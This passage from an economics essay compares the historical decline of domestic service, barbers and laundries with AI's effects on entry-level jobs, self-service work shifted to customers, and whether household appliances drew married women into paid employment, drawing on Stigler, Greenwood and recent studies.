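| Rise in servants' money wages | 129% | 172% |
| Rise in family income | 119% | 135% |
| Rise in wages relative to income | 5% | 16% |
| Fall in servants per family that this would cause | 10% | 29% |
| Actual fall in servants per family | 36% | 43% |

By this estimate, rising pay explains little of the decline in domestic service before 1940 and about half or more of the decline in the 1940s. The earlier decline therefore fits displacement or some other loss of demand, while the later one fits workers leaving. This split is rough because Stigler called his elasticities tentative, and money wages exaggerate the rise in pay, since fewer servants received room and board as part of it over time. The wage and income figures also start in 1899 and 1939, a year before the counts.

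Stigler did not think that workers leaving service was important even in the 1940s. He wrote that competition from other industries for Black women "has not yet become a strong force" in reducing the number of servants. His evidence was that servants' full-time earnings rose by 165 percent in that decade, compared with 132 percent for all workers. But if workers were leaving, servants' pay should rise faster than average as their numbers fell, so his figures are evidence against his view.

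### Immigration, war and better jobs

Immigrants made up more than a fifth of female servants in the United States in the first decade of the twentieth century, but one-seventh by 1930, when immigration had almost stopped. The loss of new arrivals must have made servants harder to find, but it can't be the main cause of the decline. The number of servants rose in the 1920s, when Congress imposed its strictest limits, and the ratio of servants to families also fell in Britain and Germany, where American quotas had no direct effect.

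War reduced the number of servants much faster. Stigler cites an estimate that the United Kingdom lost two-thirds of its servants between 1939 and 1944, while the United States and Canada lost about a fifth of theirs. No appliance spread quickly enough to explain the British loss, so most of those workers must have left for war work or military service. Many never returned to service, and England went from 37 servants per 1,000 people in 1931 to 17 in 1951. After the First World War, by contrast, the British ratio had recovered most of its loss by 1931. This supports Stigler's view that the lasting effect of a war depends on whether women can find other jobs afterwards.

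Some women avoided domestic service even where it paid well. In 1908 Maine's labor bureau reported about 10,000 unfilled permanent jobs for servants in the state's cities and towns. Servants there earned a median of $4 a week plus room and board, more than women in shops and factories. The bureau blamed snobbery, describing a "distinct line of social caste" between servants and other female workers. Stigler doubted that the shortage was so large, because Maine had only about 10,000 servants in all, and he presumed that the families wanting more were offering low wages. Still, if women disliked the work itself, they could leave as soon as they found a job with comparable pay, and families would have lost servants well before other work paid much more.

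### Fewer families rich enough to hire

Besides technology, Stigler's favorite explanation for the decline was a more equal distribution of income. In 1935–36 the 2.6 percent of families with incomes above $5,000 accounted for 46 percent of all spending on servants. If the richest families' incomes fall relative to the average family's, the number of servants can fall even while the country gets richer.

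He tested this by comparing the states in 1940. For each state he estimated the share of income going to the top 1 percent of people, then related the number of servants to that share, servants' wages and average family income. Each additional percentage point in the top 1 percent's share went with about half a servant more per 100 families. An extra $100 in a servant's yearly wage went with about one servant fewer. Average family income made no measurable difference, but it was so closely correlated with servants' wages (0.94) that the regression could hardly separate the two.

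The result may depend heavily on Delaware, where the top 1 percent received 32 percent of income, twice the share in Florida, the next highest state. Even if the estimate is correct, the top 1 percent's share would have had to fall by five percentage points to explain the 1940s, when the number of servants per 100 families fell by about 2.6. In most states that would have been roughly half of the top 1 percent's share, which was between 6 and 14 percent of income in 1940.

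International comparisons loosely fit the idea that income inequality increases the number of servants. India and South Africa had more than twice as many servants per person in the 1930s as the United States had in 1940, although they were much poorer. Stigler had no figures on income inequality in other countries, so he could not test whether it was the reason.

### Who the servants were

More than nine in ten servants were women, and immigrants and Black women together made up more than half of them from 1900 on. By 1940 nearly half were Black. Stigler attributed this to the low status of the work, the lack of any educational requirement and discrimination in other industries. A laundress who lost her customers to a washing machine could not become a typist if offices would not hire her.

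The share of employed Black women who worked in domestic service fell from 60.3 percent in 1940 to 42.1 percent in 1950. Over the same years the number of Black women in the workforce grew from about 1.5 million to 1.9 million, so the number in service fell only from roughly 900,000 to 800,000. The number who worked outside both domestic service and farming rose from about 350,000 to 900,000. Most of the fall in the share came from growth in other jobs rather than a decline in the number of Black servants.

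Since the total number of servants fell by at least 370,000 in the 1940s, most of the decline was not among Black women. We would expect this if workers were choosing to leave, because white women had more alternatives and could leave sooner. But the census totals can't show whether a particular maid found a factory job, retired or went without work, and the women in new jobs in 1950 may have been the maids' daughters.

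### Following displaced workers one by one

Answering that question requires finding the same woman in two censuses, which is hard if she changed her name when she married. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) did this for telephone operators, the closest well-measured case, by using family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to link women between censuses ten years apart.

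Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators city by city with mechanical switches that let customers dial their own calls. In each smaller city, the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost immediately. Feigenbaum and Gross compared operators in those cities with operators in cities that had not switched, and with similar working women from the same neighborhoods.

A decade later, women whose exchange had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators, a reduction of about a third. Those over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Operators who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation, and the typical pay of their occupations was about 5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The pay figure uses each occupation's median pay in 1940, not the women's own earnings,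 so it misses pay cuts within an occupation.

The switch hurt the women who held switchboard jobs. Young women who entered the workforce afterward were just as likely to have jobs as young women had been before, because growth in secretarial and restaurant work made up for the lost switchboard jobs.

Servants probably fared worse than telephone operators in some ways and better in others. Operators were almost all white and American-born, and the secretarial jobs that absorbed their successors were mostly closed to Black laundresses, who may have suffered more. But a telephone exchange could switch to automatic dialing overnight, while domestic service shrank over decades, so more of its decline could happen through women retiring or never entering.

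### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Economists studying AI have the same trouble telling causes apart, though they have monthly payrolls instead of a census every ten years. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then divided them into five groups.

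The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at the firms in its sample rose by about 6 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by 4 percent in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no such gap.

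The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost their jobs. Young workers' rate of leaving their employers fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve analysis, also found that fewer people were moving into these jobs from outside the workforce, and that layoffs were not the main cause. At the telephone exchanges, by contrast, the women already in the job were the ones who suffered.

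Base pay has grown at much the same rate for young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and starting pay for young new hires shows no clear link with exposure. As with servants before 1940, flat relative pay does not show whether employers want fewer workers or fewer people want the jobs. Employers rarely cut salaries, and base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the earnings in many exposed jobs. Young people may also be avoiding these occupations, which would hold pay up. Pay did rise somewhat faster for young software developers than for older ones after ChatGPT appeared, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list a smaller supply of applicants among the possible reasons.

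The best evidence that AI caused the job losses is where they occurred. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell in occupations where people mostly used the chatbot Claude to do tasks for them, but did not fall consistently where people mostly used it for help with tasks. Interest rates and remote work do not obviously explain that difference.

Other findings weaken the case. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. Young workers in exposed jobs also gained ground during the pandemic and began losing it before ChatGPT was released. The pattern is much weaker outside ADP's clients, which are mostly larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in ADP's payroll records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes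 zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused.

### The interest-rate explanation

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, blame the Federal Reserve for most of the decline in job vacancies. They examined 238 million American job postings. Vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, when the Fed began raising interest rates, and fell sharply for more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the decline in the occupations they studied had happened by mid-2023, when firms could hardly have reorganized their work around a new chatbot.

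They also explain why a general hiring slowdown would seem to affect mainly young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and every employer stops hiring for a year without laying anyone off. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the workers aged 22 turn 23 and nobody replaces them. Each older group stays the same size, because as many workers age into it as age out of it.

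This arithmetic is correct, and it explains why hiring fell first for the youngest workers, but not why hiring in exposed occupations fell and stayed low. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap hardly changed, and it kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Their adjustment is weaker than it sounds, because the sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries rather than the office jobs at issue. In an earlier reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they accepted that interest rates affect overall employment, but not that they explain the extra fall in entry-level hiring. The most reasonable reading is that higher rates started the decline but don't explain well why it continued into 2026.

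### Danish firms that did and did not adopt chatbots

A more direct test is to compare employers that adopted AI with those that did not. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT came out, workers who used chatbots had the same earnings and hours as similar workers who did not, and the data rule out average differences larger than 2 percent. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not.

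That is strong evidence that adopting chatbots did not cause the early decline in Denmark. It would not capture any effect that spreads beyond the adopting firm, for instance if employers without chatbots also stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own came into wide use.

Chatbot users in the survey were more likely to change occupation, and those who moved tended to go into better-paid work. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. This looks more like workers leaving than workers being displaced, although ambitious workers may be quicker both to try new tools and to change jobs. Most users (85 percent) said they spent the time chatbots saved them on other tasks, as housewives had done.

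### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies sometimes state the cause of layoffs themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That would be less than 3 percent of the 7.4 million Americans who, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025.

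The count has errors in both directions. It includes only announced cuts for which a company named AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people quit, which seem to be how young workers are losing ground. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026, roughly twice the monthly average for announced layoffs. But a company may also name AI because it sounds better than falling sales. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, and AI's real effect on jobs is unlikely to have fallen by 97 percent in five months.

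Goldman has also tracked people who have lost jobs since 2025 in occupations exposed to AI. They took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work, and younger ones about three. The age pattern matches that of the telephone operators, and the size of the effects matches that of earlier technologies since 1979. The comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of a weak market for office workers, which would also make a new job harder to find.

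Recessions make the causes even harder to separate. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. An employer may have technology that could replace some of its staff but wait years, until sales fall, to use it. Interest rates and AI could then both be causes of the same layoff, since the job is cut because of the downturn but may not return afterward because software can do the work.

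## Paid work that becomes unpaid work for the customer

A paid job can disappear while people go on doing the work. When a bank closes a branch because its customers now deposit checks on their phones, the customers do the teller's work without pay. In self-service like this, a customer uses a tool to do for herself what she used to pay someone else to do. Automation also ends the paid job, but a machine does the work, so nobody has to give up time for it.

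Most household machines remove some work and shift some to the customer. A washing machine automates the scrubbing, but a family that used to send its clothes to a laundress now has to load the machine, hang up the clothes and iron them. The writer Astra Taylor uses the word "fauxtomation" for technology that causes people to lose jobs or pay while people still do the work around the machines. BBC Science Focus' *How AI is about to change your job* gives the example of shoppers scanning their own biscuits.

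### How self-service looks in the statistics

Suppose a supermarket takes $50,000 a day from 1,000 customers. Its cashiers spend three minutes on each customer, and the rest of the staff work 200 hours a day. The store could have customers scan their own groceries, which takes them four minutes each, or buy a machine that scans a whole cart. Either way, the checkout would still need five hours of paid work a day.

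| | Cashiers scan | Customers scan | A machine scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hours at the checkout | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Customers' hours of scanning | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| Sales per paid hour, whole store | $200 | $244 | $244 |

Official statistics would look the same in the last two columns, because statisticians count only paid hours. In both, paid hours fall by 45 and sales per paid hour rise by 22 percent. Customers lose less than the full 67 hours, since they would have spent most of that time standing at the register anyway.

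In the New York Times essay *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork*, the Oxford economist Frey (2026) argues that shifting work onto customers is why digital technology raises labor productivity and profits but leaves people feeling overburdened. In *The true cost of shadow work*, the Financial Times columnist Foroohar (2023) suspected instead that this shift was one reason for weak productivity. "Shadow work" is the social critic Ivan Illich's 1981 term for all unpaid work, and later writers applied it to tasks that companies hand to their customers.

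The effect on measured productivity depends on what customers stop buying. A supermarket that passes work to its customers still sells the groceries but uses fewer paid hours, so its measured productivity rises. When a family stops using a lawyer, the lawyer's fee and hours both drop out of the national accounts. This lowers average output per hour, because a lawyer produces more per hour than the average worker, whereas losing a low-paid laundress raises it. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) warn in *AI, household time, and productivity* that an innovation can appear to lower productivity because it moves work into the home, where statistical agencies collect far less data.

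### Barbers, hairdressers and laundries

Better machines have also moved work out of the home. Stigler compared several trades that sold services most families could also provide for themselves. The census did not separate barbers from hairdressers, so he counted the men as barbers and the women as hairdressers. The rates below are his counts of workers divided by the number of families.

| United States | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 |
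|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbers per 1,000 males | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Hairdressers per 1,000 females | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Power laundry workers per 1,000 families, one or two years earlier | 6.3 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Dry cleaning and dyeing workers per 1,000 families, one or two years earlier | | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Stigler blamed the barbers' decline on the safety razor. King C. Gillette's company sold 91,000 razors in 1904 and 451,000 in 1915, and the government gave one to each soldier in the First World War. The price stayed at $5 for a decade or more, then fell to $1 when Gillette's patent expired in 1921.

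The dates fit this explanation poorly. The number of barbers per male rose in the 1920s, just after the razor became cheap, and fell fastest in the 1940s. Between 1939 and 1948 barbers' full-time earnings rose by 146 percent, against 121 percent for all workers, which suggests that barbers were becoming scarce. Better jobs may have drawn them away, or state licensing laws may have kept newcomers out. Stigler found that states with longer apprenticeships had neither noticeably fewer barbers nor better-paid ones.

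There were too few barbers to shave most American men every day. In 1930 there were about 240 men and boys for each barber. A barber who spent 15 minutes on each shave could shave 40 of them in a ten-hour day, or one in six, if he cut no hair. So when American men decided to be clean-shaven every day, most had to shave themselves. Much of the shaving at home was extra output, like the second clean sheet on the bed, and barbers still cut men's hair.

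Hair waving moved from the home to paid hairdressers, then partly back to the home. Charles Nessler invented the basic machine for permanent waves in 1905, and by 1925 hairdressers were giving more than 2 million a year. Short "bobbed" hair brought in more customers. In the 1940s companies began selling home waving kits, and the number of hairdressers per woman fell by almost a quarter.

Power laundries employed 124,000 people in 1909 and 317,000 in 1948, but their workforce relative to the number of families peaked around 1929 and then shrank as washing machines spread. Stigler thought the washing machine had probably moved a good deal of laundry back into the home. Dry cleaners kept growing because few families could clean a wool suit at home.

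Four things seem to have decided which way the work moved.

The first was the cost of the machine. Almost any man could afford a dollar razor, but early hair-waving machines and power laundry equipment paid off only if many customers shared them.

Doing the work at home saved the customer time for some services but took more time for others. A daily shave took 15 to 30 minutes in a barber's chair, so a busy man saved time as well as money by shaving himself. Using a laundry took little of the customer's time, so washing at home added hours of work. Stigler expected women with jobs to use beauty parlors more than housewives did. In 92 large cities in 1939, parlors took in more money per family where more families had no children under 18. He took the absence of children as a sign that wives were more likely to be earning.

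Skill mattered because the safety razor made shaving easy without practice, and the home kit later did something similar for waving hair. Privacy may have mattered too, since some people would rather not have strangers handle their dirty linen, but Stigler gives no evidence of this and laundries found plenty of customers.

### A break-even calculation

These considerations fit into a single comparison. Leaving aside privacy and enjoyment, doing the work yourself pays if

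fee saved > (extra hours × value of an hour) + cost of the tool + expected cost of mistakes

Extra hours are the time customers spend doing the job themselves minus the time they would have spent dealing with the professional. Shaving at home took less time than going to the barber, so the extra hours were negative and customers readily switched to the razor.

*Unpaid Work in the AI Age* (Coyle, 2026) gives a modern example. A British lawyer might charge £12,000 to administer a parent's estate and apply for probate, the legal authority to deal with a dead person's property. Chatbots can increasingly do much of the paperwork for free. The fee in this table comes from Coyle, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

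| | Without a chatbot | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fee saved | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Family's extra hours | 120 | 50 |
| Cost of the tool | £0 | £100 |
| Expected cost of mistakes | £4,000 (a 20% chance of losing £20,000) | £2,000 (a 10% chance) |
| Break-even value of an hour | £67 | £198 |

A family that values an hour at £100 would hire the lawyer if it had no chatbot and do the work itself if it had one. A family that values an hour at £30 should do the work itself either way. If it hires the lawyer anyway, it probably values the risk of a mistake at far more than £4,000, and a chatbot will change its decision only if the family trusts the answers.

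Smaller tasks come closer to break-even. If an accountant charges $250 for a tax return that the customer could do with a $20 subscription and six extra hours of work, the customer breaks even when their time is worth about $38 an hour. At $12.02 an hour, the rate the BEA uses to value housework, the customer saves about $158 by doing the return. Someone who could earn $50 an hour after tax loses $70.

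### Gershuny's self-service economy

Jonathan Gershuny, whose diary studies came later, built a theory of the whole economy on this kind of choice in his 1978 book *After Industrial Society? The Emerging Self-Service Economy*. He argued that households were buying machines and supplying the labor themselves, with a car in place of bus and train tickets, a television in place of the cinema and a washing machine in place of the laundry. Factories kept reducing the labor needed to make machines, but a laundress or a bus driver could not speed up nearly as much. Service wages had to keep pace with factory wages, so services became more expensive relative to machines. Many forecasters of the time instead expected people to spend ever more of their income on services as they got richer.

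This leaves out the customer's time. If all wages double, the laundress costs twice as much, but the customer's time is also worth twice as much, and only the machine becomes relatively cheaper. Rising wages therefore push people toward self-service mainly when the machine is a large part of the cost of self-service. If the customer's time is the larger part, the machine has to reduce the hours needed before self-service is worthwhile.

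Child care shows the limit of Gershuny's theory, because no machine cuts its hours by much. Coyle and colleagues report that eight kinds of paid work that households could do themselves, including child care, home health care and food services, grew from about 11 percent of American non-farm jobs in 1990 to 15.7 percent in 2025. The theory fits laundry and transport, but people have been handing more work in these services to paid workers.

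### Frey's argument about AI

Frey applies the history of self-service to chatbots. He begins with a rat in his garden. He would normally have called an exterminator, but he asked ChatGPT, which suggested a cage trap baited with meat. (The rat ignored it.) His argument has these steps:

- People now ask chatbots about matters they would once have taken to a professional.
- Earlier technologies, from the washing machine to self-checkout, handed paid work to customers.
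- Chatbots extend this to work that took years of training, such as law and medicine.
- People notice the fee they save more than the evening they give up, so the unpaid work builds up unnoticed.
- As customers leave, professionals become harder to find.
- Nobody measures the customers' hours, so the shift disappears from the statistics.

He concludes that AI is moving a large amount of labor from workers to consumers, who risk drowning in it.

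Frey's history is partly right. He writes that the laundress's former clients displaced her, but until 1930 she lost more work to power laundries, which employed other people. Banking fits his argument better. According to AI Directory, which summarizes one of his Financial Times columns, cash machines did not quickly wipe out tellers' jobs, partly because they let banks serve more customers at lower cost. Online and mobile banking did more damage to those jobs because customers no longer needed to visit. Frey suggests judging a job by whether the customer can do without it, which is a better test than whether a machine can do it.

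The claim that unpaid work is piling up is weaker. American adults did about as much home production in 2025 as in 2005, even as they took over checkout, banking and travel booking, which suggests that this earlier self-service did not overload them. Coyle and colleagues found that time spent on most detailed activities changed by only around five minutes over the two decades before 2024. Time diaries do miss some of this work, such as disputing a bill on a phone while watching television, and most of those years came before chatbots. Coyle (2024) makes a narrower complaint that is easier to defend, which is that technology companies cut costs by passing tasks to users and there is remarkably little evidence that the users benefit.

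### What people ask chatbots

Frey's main evidence that people use chatbots in place of professionals is a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to more than 70 percent by July 2025. A more recent OpenAI figure, quoted in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), is 62.7 percent. The share across all use is lower, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage and excludes company plans and the coding tool Codex.

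Most of these messages do not replace a paid expert. The largest topic in the ChatGPT study, practical guidance, includes tutoring, how-to advice and help with creative ideas. Google's researchers published a more detailed breakdown in July 2026. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, sorted about 10 million conversations with Google's chatbots from two weeks in April into the categories of the American Time Use Survey. More than 86 percent were unrelated to paid work:

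| Share of all conversations worldwide | Percent |
|---|---|
| Socializing, relaxing and leisure | 26.4 |
| Education | 20.7 |
| Household activities | 11.0 |
| Personal care, including looking after one's own health | 9.0 |
| Shopping | 5.2 |
| Professional and personal services, such as legal, medical and financial | 4.8 |

If legal, medical and financial questions are the ones that compete with professionals, they are a small share. Some personal care questions compete with professionals too, but the two categories together make up less than 14 percent of the total.

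Small shares can still matter to a profession. In the United States, the share of conversations about professional and personal services was more than seven times the share of people's time spent on them. For government services and civic duties, the ratio was almost 20. People ask a lot about these tasks relative to the time they take, but the ratios don't measure how much work anyone did with the answers.

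Frey reports that roughly one in four Americans used AI to help file their taxes. Google's two weeks of data ran from April 6 to April 19 and included the filing deadline, so taxes probably also inflate its ratio for government services. Google's *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy* puts licenses, fines, fees and taxes at 40.1 percent of the government and civic questions. Few people ever paid someone to renew a driver's license, and many taxpayers already filled in their own returns. Coyle cites an estimate that Americans spend six working days a year dealing with government bureaucracy, and a chatbot that shortens this reduces unpaid work.

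OpenAI says 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week concern health insurance, such as comparing plans and handling claims. Before ChatGPT, people mostly did that insurance work themselves too, or left it undone.

### What people would have done without a chatbot

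Whether a chatbot takes work from a professional depends on what the customer would otherwise have done.

| Without the chatbot, the customer would have | Professional's paid work | Customer's unpaid hours | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid a professional | Falls | Usually rise | Probate |
| Done it alone | No change | Usually fall | License renewal |
| Gone without | No change | Rise | Checking a hospital bill |

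Only the first row shows the transfer that Frey describes. Conversation records don't show which row a question belongs in, so neither OpenAI's data nor Google's can confirm or refute his claim. Chatterji and colleagues suggest, in a passage quoted by National Review, that AI's impact on home production may be at least as large as its impact on paid work. That is plausible, but they counted messages rather than completed chores.

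Americans spend 17.8 hours a week on cooking, shopping, cleaning and similar work. Iscenko and colleagues estimated that saving 0.5 to 5 percent of that time would be worth $15 billion to $149 billion a year. They assumed those percentages because nobody has measured the actual savings. Their estimate also leaves out the first row, where the customer does more unpaid work and gets a smaller bill.

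Many personal chores have no professional to displace. *LifeVal* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle personal tasks, asked 3,837 people what they would pay for help, because many of the tasks had no comparable market wage that could be used to value them.

Frey's best example of a benefit also belongs in the last row. A family used the chatbot Claude to cut a hospital bill from $195,000 to under $33,000 by finding duplicate charges and coding errors, and Frey accepts that they might not otherwise have had access to an accountant. The consultancy MPT Solutions replied in *What Looks Like Busywork Is Mostly Rent* that no professional lost work, because nobody had been auditing the bill. The reply is convincing for this family, but people tell such stories because they ended well, and one bill can't show how often chatbots replace paid advisers.

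Other evidence only suggests that access has improved. In late 2025, ChatGPT received more than 580,000 health messages a week from people in American "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. Without ChatGPT, some of those people would have phoned a doctor and others would have done nothing.

Google's researchers found that around half of medical, legal, financial and government questions came outside office hours, and compared this to keeping the offices open around the clock. If people asked at a steady rate through 16 waking hours a day, about 64 percent of questions would fall outside a 40-hour office week. People therefore ask more of these questions per waking hour while the offices are open. A chatbot may still be the only place to ask at ten at night, but the timing isn't evidence that closed offices are the main reason people use one.

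Frey argues that customers who don't hire an expert lose the expert's judgment. He says an accountant points out a deduction that the taxpayer didn't know existed, whereas a chatbot answers only the question the customer thought to ask. His hospital example weakens that distinction, because the chatbot helped find billing errors, which he says a specialist would have noticed. A chatbot can also ask about the customer's circumstances before it answers.

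Checking the answer is the harder problem. A lawyer who mishandles an estate may have to pay for the mistake, but a family that relies on a chatbot usually bears the loss itself and may not discover the mistake for years. In the probate example, raising the chance of a £20,000 mistake from 10 to 40 percent would cut the break-even value of an hour from £198 to £78, so the family that values its time at £100 an hour would go back to the lawyer.

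Better tools could also cut the family's hours. If an AI agent reduced them from 50 to two, with the same risk of mistakes, nearly everyone would do without the lawyer. The lawyer would still lose the work, but the family would take on very little of it, so this would be automation more than self-service.

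## Whether appliances sent married women into paid jobs

In 1900 about 5 percent of married American women had paid jobs, and by 1980 about half did. Appliances spread over the same decades, so some of the time they saved may have gone into paid work instead of cleaner houses. Greenwood and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *Engines of Liberation*. They argue that married women took jobs because appliances cut housework enough to leave time for full-time work. They accept that attitudes also changed and that more jobs came to require mental skill instead of physical strength, but they hold that women could not have taken those jobs without appliances.

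### The model behind the claim

Greenwood and colleagues built a model of the economy rather than following individual women. They set its parameters using American data and checked whether it produced a rise in women's employment similar to the actual one.

Each couple in the model has a working life of fifty years. The husband always has a job. The wife does all the housework, and she either works a 40-hour week for pay or has no job at all. The couple can run the home in one of two ways. With the old equipment, housework takes 58 hours a week. With modern appliances it takes 18 hours and yields eight times as much, because the stock of appliances per person grew eightfold between 1925 and 1980. Home goods come from machines and hours in fixed proportions:

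n = min{d, ζh}

Here n is home goods, d is machines, h is hours of housework, and ζ is how much an hour of housework accomplishes. Output equals the smaller of the two terms, so adding hours without adding machines doesn't raise output.

The wife weighs the goods her pay would buy against the leisure the job would cost. Greenwood and colleagues gave each adult 112 waking hours a week and pooled the couple's leisure, which leads to these figures:

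| Weekly hours for a couple | Old equipment | Modern appliances |
|---|---|---|
| Waking time | 224 | 224 |
| Husband's job | 40 | 40 |
| Housework | 58 | 18 |
| Leisure if the wife has no job | 126 | 166 |
| Leisure if the wife has a job | 86 | 126 |
| Share of leisure that her job costs | 32% | 24% |

The appliances save exactly as many hours as a job takes, so a couple with modern appliances and two jobs has as much leisure as a couple with the old equipment and one job.

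In Greenwood and colleagues' model, appliances are at first too expensive for couples to buy. By 1980 the average man could pay for a full set with about 264 hours of work. Greenwood and colleagues assumed that the price, measured in working time, fell by 8.3 percent a year, so the set was about 765 times as expensive in 1905, more than the average man would earn in his lifetime. Each couple knows that prices will keep falling and decides when to buy. Rich couples buy first, and wives tend to take jobs when their households get the appliances. The model also includes the rise in women's pay from 48 percent of men's in 1900 to 59 percent in 1980.

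To separate the two causes, Greenwood and colleagues changed one at a time and let the model settle:

| What changes after 1900 | Wives with paid jobs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Women's relative pay rises | 10% |
| Appliances become cheap | 28% |
| Both | 51% |

Appliances alone account for 28 of the 51 points, or about 55 percent. Appliances and higher pay for women together add 13 points more than the sum of their separate effects, because better pay draws more women into jobs when they have less housework. Appliances therefore add 28 points if they are counted first, but 41 if they are counted after the rise in women's pay.

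### Hours that the model takes as given

The fall in housework from 58 hours a week to 18 comes from Lebergott, whose figure for 1900 rests on the errors that Ramey found. Ramey estimates that married housewives still did 52.5 hours a week in 1960. If housework had fallen only to that level, a wife's job would have taken 30 percent of the couple's leisure, compared with 32 percent with the old equipment. That drop is less than a fifth of the one in the model.

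Ramey's figures do not rule out the claim. A machine can reduce the hours of housework a home needs without reducing the hours a housewife chooses to spend on it. If housewives used their washing machines to get more clean clothes, a woman who wanted a job could still have washed only as much as before and saved the time. In the 1965 diaries, employed women did less housework than housewives, which is consistent with this, though that gap could exist without any machines.

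Jones, Manuelli and McGrattan objected to the model's assumptions. A couple in the model can choose only between the two fixed packages of machines and hours, so it can't use a washing machine to do the wash more often. The time saved can become leisure or paid work but not more housework, which is where much of it went between the 1920s and 1965. Greenwood and colleagues call the fixed proportions harmless, since any other production formula would give the same results when couples have only two packages. This is true only because the packages already set the hours of housework at 58 and 18.

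Greenwood and colleagues also solved a version of their model in which couples could choose any number of machines and women any number of working hours. There, as in Ramey's model, cheaper machines lead women to do more paid work only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. They used an elasticity of about 1.5, between two published estimates of 1.23 and 2.45, and found that appliances explained about half of the rise. They cautioned that both estimates were based on business cycles and ignored long-run trends. Ramey's long-run estimate of 0.8 is weak, but it would reverse their result.

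In a model by Jones and his co-authors, the narrowing gap between women's and men's pay could explain the rise in married women's paid work since 1950. Greenwood and colleagues point to evidence that the gap hardly changed between 1955 and 1980, when married women were entering jobs quickly. Neither model fits every decade well, so answering the question requires data on actual households.

### Working wives who could afford appliances

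Households with working wives may own more appliances because they have two incomes. Bose, Jain and Walker, writing for the website Ideas for India, tested this with the Second World War, when American factories hired many women to make war supplies. Women's employment rose more in counties where such factories opened. After the war, a county with 6 percentage points more women at work had about 7 points more households with refrigerators and washing machines. Appliances also spread further where paid household help had become scarcer.

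A war factory could have raised appliance sales in ways other than employing women. It also paid men, so a family could buy a refrigerator with the husband's wages, and it may have brought new houses with modern wiring. The result shows that jobs can lead to appliance purchases, but it doesn't rule out that appliances also led women to take jobs.

Bose et al. take their interpretation from Cowan, who thought that housewives looked for jobs because they needed the work, not because they had spare time. A washing machine and an occasional frozen dinner then let them work without lowering the family's standard of living. In both this account and the "engines of liberation" account, appliances make a job manageable, but Cowan thinks something else made women want one.

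### Refrigerators, plumbing and dryers in American censuses

Two studies used American census data to try to isolate the effect of household equipment on women's work, and they reached different conclusions about which equipment mattered and when.

Cardia (2008), in *Household Technology*, compared about 3,000 American counties in 1940 and 1950. The share of homes with a modern refrigerator nearly doubled, and the share with a private bath or shower rose from 59 to 72 percent. Women's labor force participation rose only from 25.3 to 28.8 percent. Because women's jobs might have led households to buy the equipment, rather than the reverse, Cardia used earlier conditions to predict which counties would get it. Population density predicted plumbing because densely populated places had laid water pipes and sewers to prevent disease. Radio ownership in 1940 predicted refrigerator ownership.

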